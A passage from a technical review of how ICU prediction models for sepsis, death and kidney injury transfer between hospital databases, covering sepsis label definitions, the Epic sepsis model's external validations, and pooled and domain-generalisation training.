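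Jeanselme and colleagues argue that one remedy, hiding the timing of measurements from the model, makes transfer worse. They tested this in MIMIC-III, using 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict survival afterwards. They compared patients admitted on weekdays with those admitted between Friday evening and Sunday evening, when staffing and laboratory hours may differ. Weekday patients averaged 3.2 blood pH tests in the first day, and weekend patients averaged 2.3.

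Their model, DeepJoint, is a recurrent network that receives the test results, indicators of which tests are missing, and the time since the last measurement. It learns to predict whether the patient will survive, which tests will come next and when. The idea is that if the network uses the same summary of the patient for several predictions, that summary will depend less on any one quirk of the records.

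The table gives the concordance index, which extends the AUROC to survival times. It measures how often, in a pair of patients, the model predicts a higher risk for the one who dies sooner.

| Method | Weekend patients, weekend model | Weekend patients, weekday model | Weekday patients, weekday model | Weekday patients, weekend model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.726 |
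| Timing and missing-test flags as inputs | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Last results plus number of tests | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.722 |
| Results in order, timing ignored | 0.687 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 0.700 |
| Hourly averages, timing ignored | 0.680 | 0.669 | 0.709 | 0.711 |

DeepJoint's performance did not drop when it was moved in either direction. However, the weekend results have a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is as large as most of the differences between methods. The weekday results are more precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.006, but they give mixed evidence against ignoring the timing. One version without timing lost 0.022 after the move. The version with hourly averages lost nothing, but it was weaker to begin with. Simply counting the tests did almost as well as DeepJoint after the move.

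The test is also mild, since the same hospital treated both groups. Weekday patients had about 1.4 times as many pH tests as weekend patients, whereas Boston's rate is four to five times that of eICU's regions. The groups differed in more than the timing of tests, as 15.2% of weekend patients died, compared with 12.7% of weekday patients. The theory behind DeepJoint covers only very small changes in the records, and Jeanselme and colleagues accept that differences between hospitals are unlikely to be that small.

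### Training on varied sampling patterns

Changing only the timing of readings is hard with hospital data, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, began with motion-sensor recordings of six human activities. They kept 20% of the readings in each recording and varied only which 20%. A network trained on randomly chosen time points recognised 79.9% of activities when the test data followed the same pattern, and 54.1% in one test where the pattern differed between sensor channels.

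The researchers then gave each activity its own sampling pattern in most of the training data. The network learned to use the pattern as a shortcut, and was right 94.0% of the time when the pattern matched the activity but 42.6% when it belonged to a different activity. The same danger exists in eICU, where Kim and colleagues found that a record of which measurements exist, without their values, predicted death better than chance, but much less well in another region.

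The proposed remedy, PRISM, keeps the timing information but trains the model not to depend on it too heavily. One network learns to fill in hidden readings, much like the SafeICU model, and another learns to reproduce which readings are present. PRISM then makes four versions of each patient's record with different readings removed and trains on the version with the largest error. Suppose a patient died and the model's predicted risks for the four versions are 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.40. The errors, measured as log loss, are 0.22, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.92, and training uses 0.92 rather than the average of 0.45. A model that relies on a particular reading will have a large error whenever that reading is removed.

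Kim and colleagues tested how well PRISM predicted death in hospital among 30,674 eICU patients, training on three regions and testing on the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.797 for ordinary training and 0.803 for the best of 12 other methods. PRISM did best in all four regions.

Most of this gain seems to come from pretraining the two networks, which raised the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.819 on its own. The varied records added only 0.006. Better handling of sampling patterns seems to have contributed less, since PRISM still reached 0.823 without the network that learns the sampling pattern. For the motion sensors, the varied records were the largest source of improvement. In hospitals, where patients and treatments change along with the timing, learning to fill in missing vital signs apparently helped more.

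PRISM's varied records must also reflect how data will differ at the new hospital, which developers usually don't know in advance. For eICU, Kim and colleagues removed only whole hours of readings. This may prepare a model for a hospital that charts less often, but not for one that orders different blood tests.

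## Defining and predicting sepsis in hospitals with different records

Doctors diagnose sepsis when they judge that an infection is damaging a patient's organs, since no monitor or laboratory test detects it directly. Few databases store that judgement in a form that software can use, so researchers use rules to infer sepsis from the tests and drugs that staff ordered. A hospital's ordering habits can therefore change both a model's inputs and the outcome it learns to predict.

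### From a definition to a label

Sepsis-3, the consensus definition in use since 2016, describes sepsis as life-threatening organ failure caused by an abnormal response to infection. Software looks for a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). This score gives zero to four points for each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys.

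Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning*, turned the definition into three steps:

1. Find a patient who received antibiotics and had a *culture*, a sample of blood or another body fluid that the laboratory checks for bacteria. If the antibiotics came first, the sample must follow within 24 hours. If the sample came first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours. The earlier of the two marks the time of suspicion.
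2. Open a window from 48 hours before that time to 24 hours after it.
3. Calculate SOFA every hour. Sepsis begins when the score rises by two or more points inside the window.

Suppose staff take a blood culture in a patient's 50th hour in the ICU and start antibiotics in the 54th. The window runs from hour 2 to hour 74. In hour 60, creatinine rises from 1.0 to 2.2 mg/dL, which adds two kidney points, so sepsis begins in hour 60.

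Other teams apply the same definition differently. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) dates sepsis from the suspicion or the SOFA rise, whichever comes first, so this patient's sepsis would begin in hour 50, ten hours earlier than under Moor and colleagues' criteria. That is a large discrepancy for models that try to give about six hours' warning. Reyna and colleagues also require the rise to come no more than 12 hours after the suspicion. If the creatinine result had arrived in hour 66, the patient would still have sepsis under Moor and colleagues' criteria but not under theirs. They also require at least 72 hours of antibiotics, so they would not count a patient whose treatment stopped after two days.

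### Missing cultures and routine antibiotics

Some databases don't have enough cultures for the first step. HiRID, from Bern, has none, and eICU has few. For these two, Moor and colleagues treated repeated doses of antibiotics as a sign of suspected infection. The table shows their patients after exclusions. The Emory data, from a hospital in Atlanta, came already labeled.

| | MIMIC-III | eICU | Bern | Amsterdam | Emory |
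|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 36,591 | 56,765 | 27,278 | 15,844 | 19,831 |
| Sign of suspected infection | antibiotics and culture | repeated antibiotics | repeated antibiotics | antibiotics and culture | supplied with the data |
| Surgical admissions | 38% | 19% | not recorded | 80% | not recorded |
| Received antibiotics | 59% | 38% | 63% | 70% | not recorded |
| Suspected infection | 45% | 17% | 56% | 10% | not recorded |
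| Sepsis | 26% | 8% | 37% | 8% | 5% |
| Died in hospital | 8% | 7% | 5% | 5% | not recorded |

Amsterdam gave antibiotics to the largest share of patients and had the smallest share with a suspected infection. Surgeons often prescribe antibiotics to prevent infection, and nobody takes cultures from patients who show no sign of infection. Only 15% of Amsterdam's patients on antibiotics counted as having a suspected infection, compared with 88% in Bern, where the rule was applied without culture data.

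MIMIC-III and Amsterdam have both kinds of record, so Moor and colleagues could compare the two rules there. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patients that both rules select divided by the number that at least one selects. It was 0.69 in MIMIC-III and 0.42 in Amsterdam. In Amsterdam, the antibiotics rule selected almost all the patients that the original rule did, so a similarity of 0.42 means that it selected about 2.4 times as many patients. Among Amsterdam's non-surgical patients, the similarity was 0.78.

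If Bern's patients resemble Amsterdam's, more than half of Bern's suspected infections could reflect routine antibiotics after surgery. Bern's data don't record which patients had surgery, so the same check isn't possible there. Bern has more than four times eICU's rate of sepsis but a lower death rate, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it because Bern's patients also differ in other ways.

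eICU has the opposite problem, since sepsis disappears when a hospital fails to send its drug records. Moor and colleagues removed every eICU hospital where fewer than 15% of patients met the definition, assuming that the missing cases were real but unrecorded. This probably removes many mislabelled patients, but it would also remove a hospital that really has little sepsis. (The final rate of 8% is below that cutoff, presumably because the researchers later dropped patients whose sepsis began before their fourth hour in the unit.)

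### A sepsis model in three countries

Moor and colleagues trained a separate model on each database. Each is an attention network, like the transformer described earlier, and estimates every hour whether sepsis will begin within six hours. The researchers withheld antibiotics, fluids and blood pressure drugs from the models, because a model given these can base its predictions on treatment the doctor has already started. The models do receive the number of times staff have measured each variable. When the researchers trained a model on these counts alone, the laboratory counts were informative, so local ordering habits can still influence the predictions.

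The model raises at most one alarm per stay, in the first hour when the predicted risk passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 80% of patients with sepsis. The figures below are averages over the MIMIC-III, eICU, Bern and Amsterdam datasets.

| | Trained on the same database | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.847 | 0.761 |
| Precision when catching 80% of cases | 39.3% | 29.3% |
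| Median warning before sepsis begins | 3.7 hours | 1.75 hours |

Moor and colleagues call the loss of precision minor, but it means many more false alarms. They adjusted every test set to contain 17% sepsis, so 170 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model detects 136 of them. At a precision of 39.3%, it also raises false alarms for 210 of the 830 patients without sepsis, or a quarter of them. At the transferred model's precision of 29.3%, that rises to 328 patients, or 40%. At the true sepsis rate of 8% in Amsterdam or eICU, only about 15% of the transferred model's alarms would be correct.

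The transferred predictions in the table combine three models. For a patient in Amsterdam, the models trained on MIMIC-III, eICU and Bern each predict a risk every hour, and the method keeps the highest. If they predict 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, the patient's predicted risk is 0.60. In every database, this did at least as well as the best single outside model. That is useful because a hospital without labelled patients can't tell in advance which outside model suits it. Training one network on the other databases' combined patients did no better, so hospitals could share models and keep their records private.

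Single models transferred less reliably. A network trained only on Emory's patients had an AUROC of just 0.59 in one of the other databases. Emory has only 35 of the 59 vital signs and laboratory values that the other models use, and its labels follow Reyna and colleagues' rules. Among models tested on the same database they were trained on, Amsterdam's had the best results, apparently because its surgical patients are easy to classify, but surgical patients in MIMIC-III were not clearly easier to classify.

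Local data recovered part of the loss. When the researchers continued training on 10% of each target site's patients, the average AUROC rose from 0.761 to 0.807, a little over half of the way back to the local models. (Rockenschaub and colleagues also moved sepsis models between databases, as the next section describes.)

These results do not show how much of the loss in performance comes from the labels. Moor and colleagues point to differences in which variables are available, how often staff measure them and how doctors treat patients. Scoring the same model against both rules for suspected infection in MIMIC-III could show how much the labels matter there, but the researchers compared only the labels.

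*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for SEP-1 (a quality measure for American hospitals), 0.89 for Sepsis-3, and 0.85 for the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The 0.09 difference between the highest and lowest is as large as the average loss when Moor and colleagues moved their models between databases. Sepsis-3 had the highest AUPRC, however, at 0.24 compared with 0.16 for SEP-1, partly because the definitions produce different numbers of cases.

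### A competition with a hidden hospital

Reyna and colleagues wrote their rules for a 2019 competition on PhysioNet. Teams received the records of 40,336 patients from Emory and the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data. The organisers withheld the records of other patients at both hospitals and of all patients from a third, unnamed American hospital system. They ran each team's chosen program on the third system's data only once, so nobody could adjust a program to that data.

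Reyna and colleagues considered the AUROC a poor guide to usefulness, because it ignores when an alarm comes. They designed a *utility score* that judges a yes-or-no prediction for every hour of every stay:

- For a patient who develops sepsis, an alarm earns points from 12 hours before the onset to 3 hours after it, with the most at 6 hours before. An alarm more than 12 hours early loses a little.
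- Staying silent about such a patient costs nothing at first, then costs more each hour from 6 hours before the onset.
- For a patient who never develops sepsis, each hour of alarm loses a little, and silence costs nothing.

The score for a hospital adds up all these points and rescales the total:

score = (U − U_silent) / (U_best − U_silent)

Here U is the program's total, U_silent is the total for a program that never raises an alarm, and U_best is the highest total possible. A perfect program scores 1 and a silent one scores 0. A negative score means the hospital would do better with no alarms.

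For example, suppose a hospital has 950 patients who never develop sepsis and stay 40 hours each, or 38,000 hours in total. Suppose also that each hour of false alarm subtracts 0.05 points, and that perfect predictions would score 900 points more than never raising an alarm. A program that earns 540 of those points and raises false alarms in 10% of the 38,000 hours loses 190 points, and scores (540 − 190) / 900 = 0.39. If it catches sepsis equally well at another hospital but raises false alarms in 30% of the hours, it loses 570 points and scores −0.03.

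The competition received 853 entries from 104 teams, but only 430 entries from 88 teams ran successfully. A conference paper by Reyna and colleagues, with almost the same title, gives the scores of the five best teams.

| Place | Boston | Emory | Hidden hospital | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
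| 4 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| 5 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |

All five teams' models scored lower at the hidden hospital than a model that never raised an alarm would have. Judging by the overall scores, this hospital carried only about an eighth of the weight, so a team could win despite failing there.

The entries with the best AUROCs in Boston and at Emory also had the best AUROCs at the hidden hospital (rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.95), but their utility scores at the hidden hospital were unrelated to their utility scores at the other two (−0.03 and 0.01). The most likely explanation is the alarm threshold, which affects the utility score but not the AUROC, and which the teams could choose only with data from the first two hospitals. The AUROC correlations show that the entries kept their order at the hidden hospital, not that their AUROCs stayed high. Most vital signs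 and laboratory values had similar distributions in all three systems, so comparing those values in advance would not have predicted the failure.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the record software that more than half of American hospitals use, and the software includes a sepsis model. Hospitals run the model in emergency departments and on ordinary wards as well as in intensive care. The first version was a logistic regression that Epic built from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and Epic suggested setting the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

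In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations there and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed two thirds of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

Part of the gap between Epic's reported accuracy and the accuracy measured at Michigan comes from how each defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the CDC and Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's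 analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis that matters less to hospitals and patients. Billing codes have another drawback for a model meant for many hospitals, because hospitals bill differently.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the study used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals must do first. It said the low threshold suits a rapid response team, which wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

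The choice of threshold can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC covers every threshold. A lack of tuning could explain it, but only if tuning includes refitting the model to local patients. The model found 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, but it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations to do so, or 38 for each of these patients.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, counting different sets of its predictions. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was counted, and 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. When scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a lactate test, were also excluded, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Antibiotics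 were among the model's inputs, and in 85% of hospitalisations with sepsis, treatment started before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's apparent skill came from data showing that doctors already suspected sepsis, a problem known as *label leakage*.

The 0.47 may make the model look slightly worse than it is, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score from the period that counted. That period is often short for patients with sepsis because it ends at treatment. For untreated patients it is the whole stay, which gives more chances for a high score.

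The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison, published in 2023, of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools these nine hospitals with two other studies and reports an AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). It attributes 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, but with 922,754 cases, even small differences would produce a percentage that high.

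### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a logistic regression, and hospitals can train it further on their own patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems after each had adopted the second version of the model. They labelled sepsis using the Sepsis-3 criteria and found the score threshold at each site that caught 60% of cases.

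| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Median stay in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
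| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The second version performed better than the first at every site, where the first had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. It kept its advantage when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, with an AUROC still between 0.80 and 0.90.

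The threshold did not transfer between sites. Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, even though both had trained the model on their own patients. Because all four sites trained it locally, the study can't show how the model performs as delivered.

Differences between patients probably explain some of the difference in AUROC between sites. Half of the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less. Many of these patients were presumably never seriously ill, and any reasonable model would rank them below a patient with sepsis. Wong and colleagues also think that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before a patient reaches hospital than when it develops during the stay.

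A model's AUROC also depends on how its predictions are scored. Lichtner distinguishes three common methods, which score one prediction at a fixed time before onset, the highest prediction of the whole stay, or every prediction separately. Emory's 0.90 was calculated with each encounter as one case. When Wong and colleagues scored every prediction separately, the same model on the same patients had an AUROC of 0.86 for sepsis within four hours and 0.76 for sepsis at any later point in the stay. Comparing AUROCs from two hospitals is therefore risky unless both studies used the same method.

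Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These were 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases in Michigan, it catches about 42% of all cases there. The share excluded depends partly on how fast a hospital's staff draw blood and its laboratory returns the result.

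Staff would still have to check between 21 and 35 alerts, depending on the site, for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. In reply to a study that had found its sepsis alerts less timely, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses its own threshold and that a lower one gives earlier alerts. A lower threshold also produces more alerts, so a hospital that wants earlier warnings would have to check even more of them.

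A model in daily use can also affect its own labels. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are half of what Sepsis-3 software checks for. The patient could then be labeled septic because of the alert, and the prediction would count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis at each site changed little after the switch to the new model. But all four sites had already been using alerts from the first version, so the earlier rates may include the same effect.

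## Moving models for death, kidney injury and sepsis between four databases

Moor and colleagues moved models only for sepsis. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction*, also moved models for death in the ICU and acute kidney injury, so their results show how much the loss in performance depends on what a model predicts. They started from 334,812 stays in Amsterdam, Bern, eICU and MIMIC-IV, the newer Boston database. The study's preprint, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), contains the full results for every pair of databases.

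The models use 52 variables: age, sex, height, weight, seven vital signs, 39 laboratory values, inspired oxygen and urine output. The inputs exclude drugs, procedures and earlier illnesses. For death, a model makes one prediction per stay, 24 hours after admission. For kidney injury and sepsis, it predicts every hour whether the condition will begin within six hours. The six hours after onset also count as positive, so the scores on these two tasks partly measure how well a model detects a condition that has already begun.

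| | Amsterdam | Bern | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays after exclusions | 20,636 | 32,338 | 182,774 | 75,652 |
| Median ICU stay | 24 hours | 24 hours | 42 hours | 48 hours |
| Surgical admissions | 72% | not recorded | 19% | 34% |
| Died in the ICU | 15.8% | 8.5% | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Kidney injury | 18.6% | 23.2% | 37.9% | 41.7% |
| Sepsis | 4.2% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 5.6% |

(The preprint prints 8.2% for Bern's death rate, but its counts, 1,097 deaths in 12,859 stays, give 8.5%.)

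Rockenschaub and colleagues found sepsis in 6.6% of Bern's patients, compared with 37% in Moor and colleagues' study. They think their figure is lower because they required at least three days of antibiotics, which excludes most routine doses after surgery.

### Results for every pair of databases

The table gives the AUROC of a recurrent neural network for each training site and test site. Bold figures are for local models, which the researchers trained and tested on different patients from the same database. "Other three" is a pooled model trained on every database except the one being tested.

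| Task | Trained on | Amsterdam | Bern | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Amsterdam | **0.839** | 0.746 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| | Bern | 0.753 | **0.859** | 0.730 | 0.756 |
| | eICU | 0.825 | 0.800 | **0.856** | 0.848 |
| | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.821 | **0.869** |
| | Other three | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.839 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | **0.885** | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
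| | Bern | 0.704 | **0.826** | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| | eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | **0.875** | 0.848 |
| | MIMIC-IV | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | **0.876** |
| | Other three | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Sepsis | Amsterdam | **0.753** | 0.672 | 0.598 | 0.673 |
| | Bern | 0.723 | **0.785** | 0.597 | 0.657 |
| | eICU | 0.697 | 0.695 | **0.741** | 0.764 |
| | MIMIC-IV | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.697 | **0.816** |
| | Other three | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.787 |

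Models trained on one other database scored lower than local models, by an average of 0.067 for death, 0.091 for sepsis and 0.122 for kidney injury. Models for death probably transferred best because death is the only one of the three outcomes that doesn't depend on local testing habits.

The direction of a move affects performance more than the distance does. Averaged over the three tasks, performance fell by 0.036 when models moved between the two American databases, 0.055 from an American database to a European one, 0.117 between Amsterdam and Bern, and 0.148 from a European database to an American one. The American databases have many more patients, and models trained on them probably learned from more kinds of patient. Both American databases are larger than both European ones, so comparing these four can't separate the effect of size from the effect of geography.

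### Why kidney injury transfers badly

Rockenschaub and colleagues' kidney injury model from Amsterdam scored 0.885 on Amsterdam data and 0.675 on eICU, a loss of 0.210. Its eICU score was 0.200 below that of a local eICU model, and the published article gives 0.200 as the largest loss. Bern's model fell further short of the local model, by 0.235 in both American databases. With each of two other types of network, the Amsterdam model lost about 0.23 when moved to eICU.

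One suspect is the label. The researchers used the criteria of KDIGO, an international body that writes guidelines on kidney disease. A patient has at least stage 1 kidney injury if any of these holds:

- Creatinine is at least 1.5 times its baseline, which is the lowest value of the past seven days.
- Creatinine has risen by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours.
- Urine output has stayed below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least six hours.

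The urine rule depends heavily on how urine is recorded. For a patient weighing 80 kg, the limit is 40 ml an hour. If a nurse records 300 ml for six hours, the rate is 50 ml an hour, which is normal. But if 120 ml of that is recorded under an item that the software doesn't search, the calculated rate drops to 30 ml an hour and the patient appears to have kidney injury. Rockenschaub and colleagues searched 12 item codes in MIMIC-IV, five in the Amsterdam database and only two text labels for all the hospitals in eICU, so they may have missed some urine in eICU.

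Missing weights can also create false cases. The software assumes 75 kg when nobody has recorded a weight. A 55 kg patient who produces 33 ml of urine an hour is above the limit, at 0.60 ml per kilogram, but appears to be below it, at 0.44. The first urine entry of a stay can hide cases, because the software treats it as one hour's output. If that entry is 180 ml collected over six hours, a low output of 30 ml an hour is counted as 180 ml an hour.

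The baseline for creatinine varies too. Suppose a patient's creatinine was 1.0 on the ward and is 1.6 on arrival in the ICU. A database that includes the ward's tests shows a kidney injury at admission, and the researchers would exclude the stay because the injury came too early to predict. A database that includes only ICU tests has a baseline of 1.6, so the same patient stays in the data and is counted as having healthy kidneys.

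Longer stays explain some of the difference in kidney injury rates. If the hourly risk were the same everywhere, doubling the length of stay would raise Amsterdam's rate from 18.6% to 1 − 0.814² = 34%, close to eICU's 37.9%. This calculation is rough because it treats every stay as having the median length. A higher rate would not by itself lower the AUROC, but it would worsen calibration.

The results in the opposite direction suggest that labels are not the Amsterdam model's main problem. The Boston model scored 0.884 on Amsterdam's patients, almost the same as the local model's 0.885. If "kidney injury" meant something quite different in the two databases, the Boston model should have done poorly in Amsterdam as well. A likelier cause is the mix of patients in the Amsterdam data. About half of the stays ended within 30 hours and most were surgical, so a model trained on them had few examples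 of the long medical stays that are common in eICU. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest a related cause, that European ICUs admit sicker patients and that what a model learns from them may not apply to milder cases. Amsterdam's high death rate supports this for patients who stay beyond the first day, but not for the many who leave before then.

Bern differs from the other three databases because kidney injury models transfer poorly both to and from it. Models from elsewhere scored between 0.645 and 0.709 there, compared with 0.826 for the local model. Bern's database stores urine output as a rate, while in the other three the researchers had to calculate the rate from volumes and times. This difference could change the label, and possibly the input as well. The study did not test this, for example by scoring the same models on a label that uses creatinine alone.

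How far ahead a kidney injury model predicts also affects how well it transfers. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports tests of several models at outside sites. At one hospital, a recurrent network had an AUROC of 0.864 at a horizon of zero hours, 0.761 at 48 hours and 0.631 at 72 hours. Deep learning models reached about 0.96 on MIMIC-IV at zero hours, when blood tests already show the injury and a model has little to do beyond recognising it.

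### The comparison with a local model

Rockenschaub and colleagues use a sepsis model trained on eICU to show why a transferred model needs comparing with a local one. It had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, so it seems to have transferred without any loss. But a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 there. (These figures differ slightly from those in the table above, but the gap is about the same.)

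A Boston hospital that adopted the eICU model would therefore lose 0.055 in AUROC, and comparing the model's two scores would not show this loss.

Comparing a transferred model with the local one can also make the transfer look better. The eICU model for death scored 0.856 on its own data and 0.825 in Amsterdam, a loss of 0.031. Amsterdam's own model scored 0.839, so more than half of that loss comes from Amsterdam's patients being harder to rank.

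A local model sets the upper limit of achievable performance only when the hospital has enough data. Amsterdam had 764 stays with sepsis, and roughly 490 of them were available for training. Its local sepsis model scored 0.753, while a model trained on all four databases, including Amsterdam's, scored 0.808. With another type of network, the Boston kidney injury model scored 0.907 on Amsterdam's patients, compared with 0.887 for Amsterdam's local model.

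### Training on several databases at once

If a model sees several hospitals during training, it should learn less about the habits of any one of them. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested this by training on three databases and testing on the fourth. The quantity they minimised was the average of the three sites' errors:

L = ⅓ · (L₁ + L₂ + L₃)

Each site has the same weight regardless of size, so one Amsterdam stay counts about eight times as much as one eICU stay in the kidney injury task.

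Over the 12 combinations of task and test site, the pooled model had an average AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.791 for the best single outside model and 0.739 for a typical one. As with the combined sepsis predictions of Moor and colleagues, the advantage of pooling is that a hospital doesn't have to choose among outside models.

The average combines opposite results for sepsis and kidney injury. At all four sites, the pooled model scored 0.014 to 0.024 higher than the best single-source model for sepsis, but 0.013 to 0.038 lower for kidney injury. On eICU, for example, the Boston kidney injury model scored 0.842 and the pooled model scored 0.804. Two thirds of the pooled model's training weight came from Amsterdam and Bern.

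Rockenschaub and colleagues think pooling works because each extra training hospital makes it more likely that one of them resembles the new hospital. They expect a pooled model to do at least about as well as the most suitable site in its training data. The kidney injury results are an exception and suggest that unsuitable sites can make a pooled model worse, at least when they count as much as the suitable one.

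The number of hospitals may also matter less than this explanation implies. MIMIC-IV comes from a single Boston hospital and eICU from about 200 hospitals, yet models trained on MIMIC-IV lost slightly less performance on average when moved to Europe (0.051, compared with 0.060 for models trained on eICU).

Later work is also mixed. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* reports that a model lost performance when moved between an American database and Amsterdam's, and that pooled training improved the results overall. By contrast, *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* reports that a model predicting which hospitalised children will need intensive care did well on a large multi-hospital dataset but much worse at one particular hospital, where a model built in the same way on local data did very well. The researchers attribute this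 to the outcome being predicted, because whether a child goes to the ICU depends on free beds, staffing and local rules, and data from other hospitals contain little information about those.

### Why pooled models overestimate risk

Pooled models ranked patients fairly well but often overestimated risk. Rockenschaub and colleagues had already recalibrated every model with *isotonic regression*, which replaces each raw prediction with the observed rate among patients with similar predictions and never gives a higher prediction a lower rate. But they recalibrated on patients from the training sites, so the corrected risks fit the rates at those sites.

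Some of the overestimates arise because outcome rates differ between databases. eICU has the lowest death rate of the four, so a model calibrated on any mixture of the other three will tend to predict too many deaths there. The same is true for kidney injury and sepsis in Amsterdam. If outcome rates were the only difference, the prevalence correction in the first section would fix this.

However, differences in base rates can't explain overestimates in every database. Amsterdam has the highest death rate, so a pooled model should tend to predict too few deaths there. Any overestimate in such a case must come from differences in patients and labels, and correcting it requires local outcome data.

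### Five training methods that aim for generality

Ordinary pooled training minimises only the average error. Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five methods that use the site labels to push a model towards patterns that hold at every site. None of these methods uses data from the test site.

*CORAL* (correlation alignment) adds a penalty when the averages of a network's internal summaries of patients, or the correlations between the parts of those summaries, differ between sites. Sites with sicker patients ought to have different summaries, so forcing them to match can remove useful information.

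*VREx* (variance risk extrapolation) penalises differences between the sites' errors. Suppose the errors at three sites are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45, with an average of 0.30 and a variance of about 0.012. The penalty is the variance multiplied by a constant, 1,000 by default, so it is about 12, far more than the average error. When an outcome is harder to predict at one site than at another, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to do worse at the easier sites.

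*Fishr* penalises differences between sites in the variance of the network's gradients. A gradient lists the small parameter changes that would reduce the network's error on one patient. If the gradients vary in the same way at every site, the network is probably learning the same thing from each.

*MLDG* (meta-learning for domain generalisation) simulates the move to a new hospital during training. At each step, it sets aside some of the training sites, makes a trial update on the rest, and measures the error on the sites it set aside. It then makes the actual update to reduce the error on both groups of sites.

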